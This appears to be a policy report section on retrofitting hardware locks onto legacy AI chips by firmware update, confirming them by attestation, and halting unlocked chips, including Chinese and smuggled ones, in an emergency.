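A firmware update is the only measure that would quickly reduce the amount of unlocked computing power. If owners of 80% of legacy chips installed a lock, the unlocked share would drop to 20% without any new sales. Sales of new locked chips would take 21 months to lower the share to 20%, assuming total computing power doubles every nine months.

The H100 appears to have the security features needed for a lock installed by firmware update. But chipmakers publish little about the security of their chips, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the world's existing AI chips could accept such an update. Each maker would have to write and sign its own version. Petrie and Aarne point out that the components on an accelerator board come from several suppliers, one of which might be able to provide a lock without the main designer's help.

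Hardware might also be added to existing servers. Nvidia lets devices from other companies read a GPU's memory directly, so a guarantee processor might fit into a spare slot. Each tray in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks has eight slots for storage drives, and some may be empty. But technicians would have to visit every server, and an owner could tamper with the data sent to the added device or pull it out.

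#### Getting owners to install it

Petrie would prefer a law that compels owners to install the update. Without such a law, the Commerce Department could make the update a condition of its "presumption of approval" for future chip exports to the same customer. The chipmaker could also make the warranty conditional on the update.

The threat of being cut off from future purchases is probably strong for a large foreign cloud company. When the world's stock of chips doubles every nine months, a company that can't buy more loses half its share in that time. But most new chips go to the United States, where companies don't need export approval to buy them. For those chips, Congress would have to pass a law, or chipmakers would have to impose the condition themselves. Losing a warranty matters much less, especially for older chips whose warranty is about to expire.

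Chipmakers would also need a reason to cooperate. Petrie suggests they might if the lock let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude.

#### Confirming the update

A regulator could check through attestation:

1. The owner installs the new firmware and raises the chip's version counter.
2. The chip produces a report giving its firmware version and the value of the counter, and signs it with its private key.
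3. The regulator checks the signature against the chipmaker's list of public keys.
4. The regulator compares the chips that have passed with the chipmaker's sales records. The rest are still unlocked, broken or lost.

The report has to include the counter's value because a chip might be running the new firmware while its counter still allowed the old one. The owner could then remove the lock the day after the check. Petrie notes that existing attestation reports may not contain this value, in which case the chipmaker would have to add it. Nvidia would also have to do extra work for the H100, because the signed checks in its Fleet Intelligence software cover only newer chips.

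The update gives an old chip no new physical protection. An owner could still install altered firmware and disturb the chip's power supply at the moment it checks the firmware's signature. Petrie and Aarne describe disturbing the power supply this way as the most common physical attack on firmware checks.

#### Why some owners would refuse

An owner who expects to defy a halt has good reason to refuse the update, because the old firmware keeps working indefinitely and raising the counter cannot be undone. Such an owner might give up a warranty and future purchases to keep a data center that nobody else could switch off. A voluntary update would therefore mostly be installed by owners who would have obeyed an order anyway.

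If a company declined to update 100,000 chips, the authority would still learn of it from the sales records, perhaps years before an emergency, and inspectors would know where to go first. An owner who wanted to avoid attention could update most of its chips and say that the rest had broken, but the regulator could ask to see the broken ones.

An emergency would be too late to start adding locks through firmware updates. Even if a chipmaker had the firmware ready, each owner would have to install it and restart the machines, and an owner willing to do that could just as easily turn them off. An update might help after the machines were shut down, by making it harder for the owner to resume computing before the halt ended.

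### Chips that Google and Amazon design

The table lists the main groups of chips that a lock designed by Nvidia would not cover, using estimates for the end of 2025. The third row includes any Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally, because Epoch AI counts all of those companies' legal chips together.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Who could add a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
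| Google's TPUs | Almost 4 million | About 20% | Google |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | At least 1.3 million | About 7% | Amazon |
| Legally acquired chips in China | A little over 1 million | Just over 5% | Huawei and other makers |
| Nvidia chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | About 3% | Nobody, without the owner's help |

Google's TPUs are the largest group of AI chips without a lock, and the group is growing. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and about half that of all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025.

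Epoch AI is fairly confident that more than 2 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips shipped in 2024 and 2025, each with about two-thirds of the computing power of an H100, but it has less evidence about Amazon than about any other maker it tracks.

A US law could require both companies to build in locks, and until then officials could call the companies. TPUs that Google has sold are a harder case. In early 2026, Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of TPUs, so Google will not control every chip it designs.

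### Huawei and other Chinese chips

The United States can't require Huawei to put an American-controlled lock in its chips. In 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would take about half of China's market for advanced AI chips in 2026. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expects Nvidia's share to fall from 66% in 2024 to roughly 8% in the coming years. A lock in Nvidia's chips would cover a shrinking share of China's new computing power.

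Huawei's output is still small. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped about 200,000 AI chips, equal to some 130,000 H100s. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory, it would still reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also casts doubt on whether Huawei can catch up.

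If these forecasts are right, Chinese-made chips would keep the world's unlocked share from falling below about 1%. Even at that share, they could still be dangerous. China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, more than OpenAI was using. Those chips belonged to many companies, but a government could order the companies to pool them.

American export policy could also add to China's unlocked stock. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make until at least 2028. If those chips had no lock, they would more than double the unlocked computing power China had at the end of 2025. Requiring a lock might prevent the sale, given how Chinese regulators reacted to the suspicion of one in the H20.

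### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power. About 480,000 arrived in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts with public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that comes from two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. Epoch AI then adjusts for possibly false allegations and for undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of smuggling, and arrives at about 530,000. The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each is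 likely to sell, and gives about 700,000. Their agreement is only moderately reassuring, because both methods rely on guesses about hidden trade and may count some of the same chips.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and may have Chinese owners. C4ADS thinks its own count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low, because the count covers only six months of government records.

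A lock on new chips would discourage future smuggling but do nothing about the chips already in China, whose owners have no warranty or legal purchases to protect. It could also make matters worse for a while, because buyers who wanted to avoid the lock would pay more for legacy chips, and owners in other countries would be tempted to sell them. An authority would need to track legacy chips as well as new ones.

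### Stopping legacy chips in an emergency

Without a lock, somebody has to turn a chip off or cut its power. The quickest way is to have the operator do it, which requires either legal authority or a willing company.

If the operator refuses, the authority can cut the main and backup power, with help from the power company and people at the site. Because legacy chips can resume work as soon as the power returns, the authority would have to keep the site disconnected for the whole halt. It would also have to stop the owner from moving the chips elsewhere, probably by posting guards.

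It also has to know where the site is. Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a public map of 86 sites that covers about 44% of the world's AI computing power. One of these sites is a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) bases its estimate partly on satellite images and the building's cooling equipment, which has to remove the heat from 170 megawatts of computing.

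A small site is much harder to find. Sellers in China's gray market have described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one of 2,000. With cooling and other equipment, 2,000 H100s would use about 2.8 megawatts, roughly as much as 2,200 American homes. The local power company would know that a customer was using that much, but many factories use at least as much. Investigators would have to visit the likely addresses, which could take days or weeks even with the local government's help.

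Finding a site abroad may not be enough to stop it. Everyone can see the data center in Inner Mongolia, but only the Chinese government can order Huawei to shut it down or send police to cut its power. Another country would have to either persuade China to act or risk war by attacking the site.
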